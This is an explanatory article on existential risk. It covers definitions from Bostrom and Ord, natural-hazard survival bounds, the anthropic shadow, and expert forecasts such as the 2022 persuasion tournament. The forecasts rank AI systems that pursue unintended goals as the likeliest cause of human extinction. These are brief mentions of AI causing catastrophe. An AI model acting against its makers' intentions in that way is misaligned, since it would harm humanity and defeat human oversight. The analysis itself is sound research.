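# The case for reducing existential risks: what experts rank as most likely, why people may underrate it, and what could be done

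## What is an existential risk, and what is the case for reducing it?

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some other event that would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Such an event is called an existential catastrophe. Writers on the subject mostly discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, but asteroids and supervolcanoes are also existential risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A small research field has since developed, along with an argument that the world should put far more effort into reducing these risks.

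Extinction, in which no humans survive, is a narrower idea than existential catastrophe. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, the term meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. A pandemic that killed about a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would be deadlier than any disaster in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe because the survivors could rebuild. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed hardly anyone, because it would permanently prevent every better future. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts only a decade as an "endurable" disaster, though a horrible one, because humanity could eventually recover from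 it.

A decade later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, which are extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity but in a way that wastes nearly all the value it could have achieved. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving nobody to enjoy the wealth they produce. In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes irreversibly wrong. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gave a simpler list of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Both use "humanity" in a broad sense. Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth,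 and Ord, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, says he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or of successors to our species.

Whether humans have died out is a question of fact, but whether a surviving civilisation has wasted its potential is partly a question of value, as Bostrom admits. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the future and still give different odds of existential catastrophe. Philosophers also dispute the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether it should be based on lost potential or on lost expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, and summed). These could differ if an event left an excellent future possible but extremely unlikely, because humanity's potential would arguably be intact while most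 of the expected value would be gone.

### How the idea took shape

In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many future lives human extinction would prevent. He and his colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could bring prolonged cold and darkness, which made extinction look like a real possibility. Some people replied that the death of everyone was only one order of magnitude worse than several hundred million deaths. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, answered that they had left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a constant population (his result implies about five billion), lifetimes of around 100 years, and ten million years as the typical span of a successful species. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes of five billion people each, or 500 trillion people. By this estimate, the stakes of extinction are about a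 million times greater than those of a war that kills hundreds of millions.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, reached a similar view without counting future people. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit held that the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old, the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion, and killing everyone would end all the human history that could still follow.

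Both men had nuclear war in mind. Bostrom's 2002 paper widened the concern to existential risks in general and argued that the gravest would come from technologies not yet built. He pointed out that humanity has always learned to manage dangers by trial and error, but the first existential disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. He thought it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%, though he called this his subjective opinion. He also complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risk. The same paper gave altruists a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His 2013 paper restated the rule and argued that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

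*The case for reducing existential risks*, a 2017 article by Benjamin Todd, brought the argument to a wider public. He wrote it for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. Ord's book followed in 2020, and its guess that the total risk over the next hundred years is 1 in 6 has been widely quoted.

### The argument, step by step

Stripped down, the case runs as follows.

1. The chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century or so is not tiny.
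2. Human activity causes most of that risk, so people can prevent it.
3. Losing everything would be far worse than losing most of it.
4. Few resources go to prevention.
5. There is useful work that more people and money could do.
6. So the world should do more.

The opening claim can't be checked against past existential catastrophes, because there is no record of any. Geology and astronomy provide frequencies for eruptions and impacts, but for AI and engineered pathogens there are mainly expert forecasts. Their reliability depends on who made them, how the question was worded and how well those people have forecast other things. 80,000 Hours concedes that people who study these risks usually do so because they already think them important, so we should expect their estimates to run high. Bostrom explains why very low estimates are also a problem. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some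 disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it does. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

How much existential risk humans cause and whether that risk can be prevented are separate questions. Answering the first requires comparing human-caused risks with natural hazards, whose rates the long survival of our species helps to bound. Any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence by itself, as Bostrom observes, but avoiding an arms race may require every state to take part, since a single defector could undo the others' work. A natural hazard can therefore be easier to prevent than a human-caused one. Showing that a risk is preventable requires evidence that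 particular measures work and that governments will adopt them.

The claim that losing everything is far worse than losing most of it is a value judgement that no forecast could establish. It rests largely on how much the lives of future generations count, and also on those lives being good. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a dissenting essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates preventing extinction from reducing existential risk and finds the case for preventing extinction neither straightforward nor certain. Someone who expects the future to hold more suffering than happiness would not see survival alone as a gain. But people who set future generations aside can still accept the case for reducing the risk. 80,000 Hours assumes a 3% chance of extinction in the next century and a population of ten billion, which gives 300 million expected deaths among people alive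 at the time, though this result depends heavily on the 3% estimate.

The claim about resources needs support from recent budgets and headcounts. 80,000 Hours' table dates from 2017, when it put AI safety research at about $10 million a year and climate change spending at over $300 billion, and it called these figures highly approximate. Counts of academic papers can mislead because, as Bostrom notes, much research bears on individual risks without using the phrase "existential risk".

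Usefulness may be the hardest to show, because nobody can observe whether a measure prevented an extinction. The evidence has to come from intermediate results, such as whether better disease surveillance catches outbreaks sooner or whether smaller nuclear arsenals make accidents less likely.

The list concludes only that more should be done to reduce these risks. If current spending is small, even a risk well below the experts' figures might justify doing more. 80,000 Hours goes much further and calls safeguarding the future the world's biggest priority. Supporting that claim requires comparing these risks with malaria, poverty and everything else that money could relieve.

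### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

80,000 Hours makes that comparison with a three-part test. Scale is how many people a problem affects, neglectedness is how many already work on it, and solvability is how easy it is to make progress. With suitable units the three multiply into a single quantity, the good that an extra dollar does:

good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

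The factors on the right are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. Based on 2017 figures, an extra $10 million would have doubled spending on AI safety research but raised spending on climate change by one part in 30,000. If the two problems were equal in scale and solvability, the next dollar would have done 30,000 times as much good in AI safety research as in climate change.

A field may be small because the world has overlooked it or because nobody knows what to do with more money, so solvability has to be assessed separately. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that existential risks do worse on solvability than global health, where results are easier to measure and decades of evidence show what works. But it judges that the scale and neglectedness of existential risks more than make up the difference. That judgement is about the value of an extra dollar at a given time. According to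 the article, its author might turn to another cause if resources for these risks grew a hundredfold.

### Comparing probabilities over different periods

Estimates of existential risk cover different periods, such as a single year, the next 50 years, the years until 2100, or the next 100 years. They can be ranked only once they cover the same period.

If the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of getting through a century safely is (1 − *p*)^100, so the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the century is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which Bostrom converts to 9.5% over a century. Multiplying by 100 gives 10%, which is close enough in this case. At 1% a year, multiplying gives 100%, but the correct figure is 63%.

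An estimate *P* that covers *n* years converts to a probability over a century in the same way, as 1 − (1 − *P*)^(100/*n*). Here are three invented forecasts, all from 2022.

| Forecast | Years covered | Implied annual rate | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% within 50 years | 50 | 0.082% | 7.8% |
| 5% by 2100 | 78 | 0.066% | 6.4% |
| 6% in 100 years | 100 | 0.062% | 6.0% |

The last forecaster looks the most worried on the stated figures, but the order reverses after conversion. The period covered by "by 2100" also shrinks as time passes, so the same 5% from a forecaster in 2026 would cover 74 years and imply a higher annual rate.

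Published comparisons also need to be converted to the same period. 80,000 Hours compares a guess by some Americans in a survey, that the chance of extinction within 50 years is 1 in 10 million, with a 1 in 5,000 chance per century that a kilometre-wide asteroid hits the Earth. The raw figures differ by a factor of 2,000, but halving the asteroid figure to cover 50 years gives the article's factor of 1,000 (though such an impact might well leave survivors). A risk per century can also be expressed as an average survival time. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord put natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which corresponds to an average survival of 10,000 centuries, or a million years.

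These conversions all assume that the risk is the same every year, but many people who worry about existential risk think it isn't. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which would be safe on the launch pad or in space but cannot stay where it is. If most of the danger lies in the next few decades, a 50-year estimate and a 100-year estimate should be nearly equal, so doubling the first to get the second would be a mistake.

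The assumption matters even more over long spans. At a steady risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting the ten million years in Sagan's calculation. A 37% chance of lasting that long would require a yearly risk ten thousand times lower. Anyone who thinks the current risk is as high as 0.1% a year and also counts on Sagan's 500 trillion descendants has to believe that the risk will fall dramatically.

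## How likely is a natural disaster to end humanity?

Natural hazards cannot pose an extinction risk as high as 0.1% a year. A species facing that risk would have about a 1 in 10^87 chance of lasting 200,000 years, and *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least that long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival record to limit the total risk from natural causes. The limit covers even hazards that nobody has discovered yet, which a sum of the known hazards would miss, because our ancestors lived through those too.

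### The survival bound

If humanity has the same chance *m* of going extinct from natural causes every year, its chance of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − *m*)^200,000, which is almost exactly e^(−200,000*m*) when *m* is small.

If *m* is 1 in 14,000, the exponent is about −14.3 and the chance of surviving so long is about 1 in 1.6 million; if *m* is 1 in 87,000, the exponent is −2.3 and the chance is 1 in 10. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore treat annual rates above 1 in 14,000 as all but impossible, and hold with "modest confidence" that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these two rates amount to risks of 0.71% (1 in 140) and 0.11% (1 in 870).

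These percentages describe how well a given rate would explain our survival. The probability that the rate is correct also depends on what one believed beforehand.

A longer record of survival puts a tighter limit on the risk of natural extinction. The 200,000-year figure is based on Ethiopian fossils of anatomically modern humans, but a more recent find in Morocco may mean our species began 315,000 years ago. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old.

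| Record of survival | Modest confidence: risk per century below | Near certainty: risk per century below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 870 | 1 in 140 |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 million years | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,400 |

The bottom row limits the risk to a whole lineage, not to a single species, because several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years while the genus survived. Other evidence points to similar numbers. The highest fossil-based estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 5,600 per century. Hominin species typically lasted about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, which suggests a risk near 1 in 10,000 per century. Modern humans are probably safer than either comparison implies. Ord points out that our species spent about 130,000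 of its 200,000 years on one continent, where a single regional disaster might have wiped it out.

The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With that figure in the same formula, the one-in-ten standard excludes only risks above 2.8% a year, which offers little reassurance. Some hazards are partly natural and partly human. A nuclear-armed state could mistake a small asteroid exploding overhead for an attack, and air travel can carry a natural disease much further than it would once have gone. The bound still helps a little in such cases. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year would have to argue that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous. The researcher Seth Baum cautions more broadly that the bound ignores how natural threats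 might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation (reported in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's 2025 review of the field, *Extinction of the human species*).

The bound also applies only to extinction, not to unrecoverable collapse, because hunter-gatherers had no civilisation to lose. If civilisation is about 5,000 years old, its survival rules out only natural risks of permanent collapse above 4.5% per century, since a higher risk would have given it less than a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long.

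### The anthropic shadow

Humanity's long survival may be poor evidence that natural risk is low, because nobody could look back on a record that ended in extinction. The risk could be high, and we could be descended from the lucky few. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named this problem and presented a simple model of it.

Earth's history can make deadly disasters look rarer than they are, because people can only look back from a planet where someone survived. If 1,000 planets like ours each had a 50% chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and a 10% chance that their inhabitants would survive one, eruptions would strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50. The 500 planets without an eruption would also have people, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The real chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times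 higher. The gap is larger for deadlier events, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to hazards whose frequency we estimate mainly from traces on the Earth, such as craters and volcanic deposits. Counting the asteroids now in the sky avoids the problem.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this objection. They supposed that a new species must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, this step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 14,000 limit rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 limit rises by less than a factor of two. This is because when the extinction rate is high, the few species that take the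 step must take it early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, those species would have about 1,000 years of history behind them, whereas humans have 200,000.

That reply fails if science cannot develop early. Suppose it always takes exactly 200,000 years. Then every species that can ask the question will already have survived 200,000 years, however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this assumption is far too rigid. If extinctions happen once every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (their paper gives 1 in 200 million). Anyone willing to believe in such unlikely survival should also allow some small chance that science develops quickly. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe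 and western Asia, so the timetable was evidently not fixed.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. The calculation with the 1,000 planets starts from a known risk and works out what the survivors will see, but someone estimating the risk has to infer it from the record. The fact that anyone is alive to do this is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, since planets where they are common usually have no survivors. Thomas shows that this evidence lowers the estimate by as much as the selection effect raises it.

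Thomas compares it to a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog watches. Each time the dog sees heads she might bark, but she never does. Her silence is evidence that there were few heads, but the man has counted the heads himself, so it gives him no further evidence about the coin. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions, knowing that none was fatal adds no evidence about how often eruptions happen. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and whose own life never depended on it. She has the same evidence about eruptions as we do, so he sees no reason for her to reach a different answer.

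For the survival bound, this means the original formula holds even if science really does take a fixed 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humanity lasted long enough to do science, and ask what the length of the record adds. Thomas replies that lasting that long is part of the evidence about the dangers we escaped. He admits that one step in his argument is controversial, namely that ordinary reasoning about chances still applies when the outcome affects how many observers there are. Turchin (2022) still thinks the anthropic shadow is real, but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which leaves at least millions of years.

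The most exotic disasters, such as vacuum decay, need a different method. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that if events like this were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such events are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite this paper for a rate of less than one such event per billion years.

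### From how often to how deadly

The survival bound applies to the total risk from all natural hazards. For a single hazard, the risk of extinction is the chance that the event happens multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Geological and astronomical evidence can provide the first number. Here are the intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, converted to centuries.

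| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, prolonged outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
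| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

Estimates of the chance that such an event would kill everyone are mostly guesswork. Large impacts and eruptions would cause most deaths by lifting dust or other particles into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash them out. The Earth would then become colder, darker and drier, growing seasons would shorten and crops would fail. Whether anyone survived would depend on how long this lasted and how much food people could store or produce without normal farming.

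### Asteroids and comets

Scientists did not confirm that asteroids cause impact craters until 1960, or propose that one had killed the dinosaurs until 1980. Yet asteroid impacts are now the natural hazard that people understand best. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that astronomers won support from both parties in the US Congress for a search programme, helped by a comet that crashed into Jupiter and by two Hollywood films. By 2020 they had found about 95% of the estimated 920 near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, and probably all four of the larger ones.

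Searches have lowered the estimated risk from large asteroids by showing that none of those found so far is on course to hit us in the next century. Most of the remaining risk comes from those not yet found. If 5% are still undiscovered, about 5% of the original 1 in 5,000 risk remains, or 1 in 100,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, citing Ord, give 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. For asteroids over 10 km, Ord puts the chance at 1 in 1.5 million in an average century and at most 1 in 150 million in the next one.

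NASA has shown that it can change a small asteroid's path. In September 2022 it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres wide, and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The European Space Agency launched a probe called Hera in 2024 to inspect the result. But a 10 km asteroid has about 250,000 times the volume of Dimorphos, and Ord was surprised to learn that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction.

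Comets hit the Earth about a hundred times less often than asteroids, but a larger share of them are big. Ord considers comets and asteroids at least 10 km across about equally likely to strike in an average century. Comets also tend to arrive faster and with less warning, on long orbits from the outer solar system. Because surveys have now found nearly all the big asteroids, he suggests that finding comets may be the more important task.

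Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from any asteroid or comet at 1 in 1,000,000 over the next hundred years. The chance that an asteroid over 1 km across hits is about eight times higher. Most asteroids in that group would be close to 1 km, and some researchers think impacts of this size would not cause a global catastrophe. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, impacts that seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Some scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think even an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs might leave some people alive.

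### Supervolcanoes

A supervolcanic eruption throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock. A 2004 estimate put such eruptions 1.1 million years apart on average, but a 2018 study reduced that to 17,000 years. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 200 chance per century is close to the newer figure. If the newer figure is right, our species has lived through about a dozen of these eruptions.

The largest volcanic eruption of the last two million years was Toba, about 74,000 years ago. Genetic evidence once seemed to show that it nearly wiped humanity out, but the dates of the apparent population crash and the eruption do not match well. Climate records from Africa show no severe volcanic winter, at least when averaged over decades, and people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most other great apes show no population crash at that time. A short, severe disaster with a quick recovery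 is still possible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause human extinction.

Ord nevertheless puts existential risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, a hundred times his figure for asteroids and comets. With one eruption every 17,000 years, this implies that about 1 eruption in 50 would be catastrophic. At that rate, the genus *Homo* has survived nearly 120 eruptions in two million years, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out more than roughly 1 in 50 causing extinction. Ord's estimate is therefore close to the highest this record permits, and the true risk of extinction could be far lower. His estimate also includes permanent collapse, which could account for some of the difference.

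Flood basalts probably played a significant part in three of the five great mass extinctions, but they are very rare and unfold over hundreds of thousands of years. Supervolcanoes could erupt with little useful warning, since nobody has observed the build-up to such an eruption. Ord says that if magma began to move under Yellowstone, geologists would have no past cases from which to judge whether an eruption was one year away or seventy.

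### Exploding stars

Radiation from a nearby supernova would produce nitrogen oxides in the atmosphere, which would damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. The star would have to be within about 30 light years to be dangerous, and none of the thousand or so nearest stars appears close to exploding. A gamma-ray burst releases about as much energy as a supernova but concentrates it in two narrow beams, so it is dangerous from further away but would miss most planets within that range. Ord found that the volume of space a burst makes lethal is about the same however narrow its beams are.

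ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the frequency of dangerous stellar events at one every 250 to 500 million years, lower than in the table above. Ord's estimate of the existential risk is lower still, at 1 in a billion per century, partly because people could shelter from ultraviolet light and farm in protective clothing.

### Does the asteroid risk refute very low guesses?

80,000 Hours concludes from its asteroid comparison that a guess of 1 in 10 million for the chance of extinction within 50 years must be too low. But the asteroid figure is the chance of an impact, which would not necessarily cause extinction. The article's notes quote Bostrom's view that an asteroid would probably need to be 3 to 10 km wide to kill everyone.

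The asteroid risk does not refute the guess of 1 in 10 million over 50 years. Ord's figure for an impact that ends humanity is 1 in 1,000,000 per century, or 1 in 2 million over 50 years. That is only five times the guess, and it includes catastrophes that leave survivors. The chance that an asteroid over 10 km wide will hit in the next 50 years is at most about 1 in 300 million, about 30 times lower than the guess.

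The survival bound can't refute the guess either, because the bound is only an upper limit and the guess is well below it. The fossil record is a better test. A 1 in 10 million chance over 50 years amounts to one extinction every 500 million years, and the Earth has had five major mass extinctions in roughly that time. If each of them would have killed us, the guess is too low by a factor of about five. But humans can store food and live almost anywhere, so some of us might have survived one or more of them.

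## Which risks do experts rank as most likely?

Most experts who have compared the risks rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction and natural hazards as among the least likely. They agree much less about the total chance of extinction by 2100, with median estimates ranging from 1% to 19%. Forecasters also disagree about whether nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is more likely to kill everyone.

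The oldest estimates in the table below come from a conference in Oxford in July 2008, whose participants guessed the chances of eight kinds of disaster. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. Ord's figures, from *The Precipice*, are one philosopher's judgement, and Aird (2020) lists them in a database of published estimates. The next two columns come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a documented record of accurate predictions, mostly about events within two years. The totals are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and Hadshar breaks them down by hazard. The last column comes from the institute's survey of AI experts, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

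| | Conference survey | Ord | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters | AI expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2008 | 2020 | June–October 2022 | June–October 2022 | May–June 2026 |
| Respondents | Conference participants | One philosopher | 80 experts | 89 superforecasters | AI experts |
| Period | To 2100 | To 2120 | To 2100 | To 2100 | To 2100 |
| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Over 10% of humans die within five years, if AI progress is rapid |
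| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | – |
| Climate change | – | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | – | 0.01% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% | 15% |

A dash means that no figure is given, not that the risk is zero. The experts' 3% for AI is the median estimate of 29 AI specialists, not of all 80 experts. The experts' 0.55% for nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on the tournament's announcement.

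The estimates cover different periods, but this explains little of the spread. If the risk stayed constant, the totals over a full century would be about 20% for the conference, 17% for Ord, 8% for the XPT experts and 1.3% for the superforecasters. Different definitions don't explain the spread either. Ord counts permanent collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, yet the conference participants gave a slightly higher total for extinction alone.

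Sandberg and Bostrom had little faith in the 2008 numbers. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians could be lower. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more likely after seeing a list of the ways it could happen.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

The organisers of the XPT wanted forecasts from both experts on the hazards and skilled forecasters, and wanted each group to try to persuade the other. Experts were hard to recruit. Two analysts classified the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, the movement Ord helped to start, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to passages from the full report that readers quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The experts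 were not a representative sample of their fields, according to the full report.

The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants made individual forecasts, then refined them in teams, arguing in written comment threads. Each team summarized the main arguments for high and low estimates. For the major hazards, participants gave probabilities of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

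The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for dates after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Those whose predictions of others' answers were closest got the highest scores. Someone who believed the risk from AI was 5%, but expected the median superforecaster to answer 0.4%, could report both figures without penalty. Bonuses went to people who predicted the others well and also wrote persuasive explanations.

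Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others think rather than for being right. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether that holds over decades. The people with the best scores tended to give lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI specialists, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were also about equally accurate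 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

The organisers left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because their funders were worried about information hazards, meaning that open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. They asked about engineered and natural pathogens only once, in a survey afterwards that most participants answered. Those figures therefore don't reflect months of debate, as the others do.

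By the end, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but their extinction estimates differed by a similar ratio on both. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. People who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for the rest, so the dispute seems to be more about how dangerous the world is in general than about which hazard is worst.

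### AI first, natural hazards last

AI has the highest extinction figure in every column that gives one. In 2008 it tied for first with weapons made by molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building machines atom by atom, at 5% each. Later rankings no longer list nanotechnology separately, so experts may not stay concerned about a risk that was once ranked highly.

Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, argued that Ord dramatically overestimates the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics, but he still rated AI the greater risk. Aird records his estimates for the next hundred years as 0.05% for existential catastrophe from AI and 0.0002% for extinction from engineered pandemics. The AI estimate is 250 times higher, though Fodor said these figures shouldn't be taken very seriously.

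This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Aird points out that many people who make such estimates have seen one another's numbers or know one another well. Two fifths of the XPT's experts had attended meetings of a movement where Ord's views were influential, so their ranking is hardly an independent check on his.

Whether AI ranks first also depends on how severe the disaster is. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

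| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 1 in 9 |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only a rough guide to what any individual believed. Still, superforecasters clearly expected most nuclear wars and pandemics to leave many survivors, but thought an AI catastrophe had a substantial chance of killing nearly everyone. The difference is more extreme in the 2008 survey. The median estimate of the chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people was 10%, compared with 1% for extinction. For AI, both medians were 5%, which suggests that respondents expected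 any AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone else too.

Natural pandemics rank higher as a cause of catastrophe than of extinction. Superforecasters thought natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe. The conference participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but half as likely to kill a billion.

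The ranking also depends on the date. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters put nuclear war at 0.001%, ten times their figure for AI. For extinction by 2050, they put AI higher, at 0.03% compared with 0.01% for nuclear war. Nuclear weapons are already dangerous, and the superforecasters evidently expected AI to become dangerous later.

In the 2026 survey of AI experts, AI's rank among the risks depends on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, both from AI and from any cause. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk this century to AI. If AI is still only a capable assistant by then, the share falls to about 30%. The estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10% in the rapid scenario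 and 2% in the slow one. The survey groups all other causes together, so it doesn't show how AI experts would now rank nuclear war against pandemics. Surveys that ask AI researchers only about AI don't show how they would rank it against other risks.

Some prominent AI researchers reject the ranking. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure for AI doom a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. His view may be close to the superforecasters', since a nuclear holocaust could fall well short of extinction. At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%.

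The XPT also asked experts and superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 extra researchers among the hazards, and both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The organisers then asked them to allocate $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything on these risks. Experts still put AI first, but in the survey after the tournament the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters considered AI underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk should receive more in total.

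### Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic?

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics 33 times as high as the risk from nuclear war. The conference participants also rated engineered pandemics the greater risk, but by only a factor of two.

Nearly all of this disagreement is about pathogens. Ord's 3.3% for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 0.01%, while his 0.1% for nuclear war is close to their 0.074%. Their estimates for AI differ by a factor of 26. Ord uses a broader definition and a longer period, but he does so for nuclear war too, where the figures nearly match.

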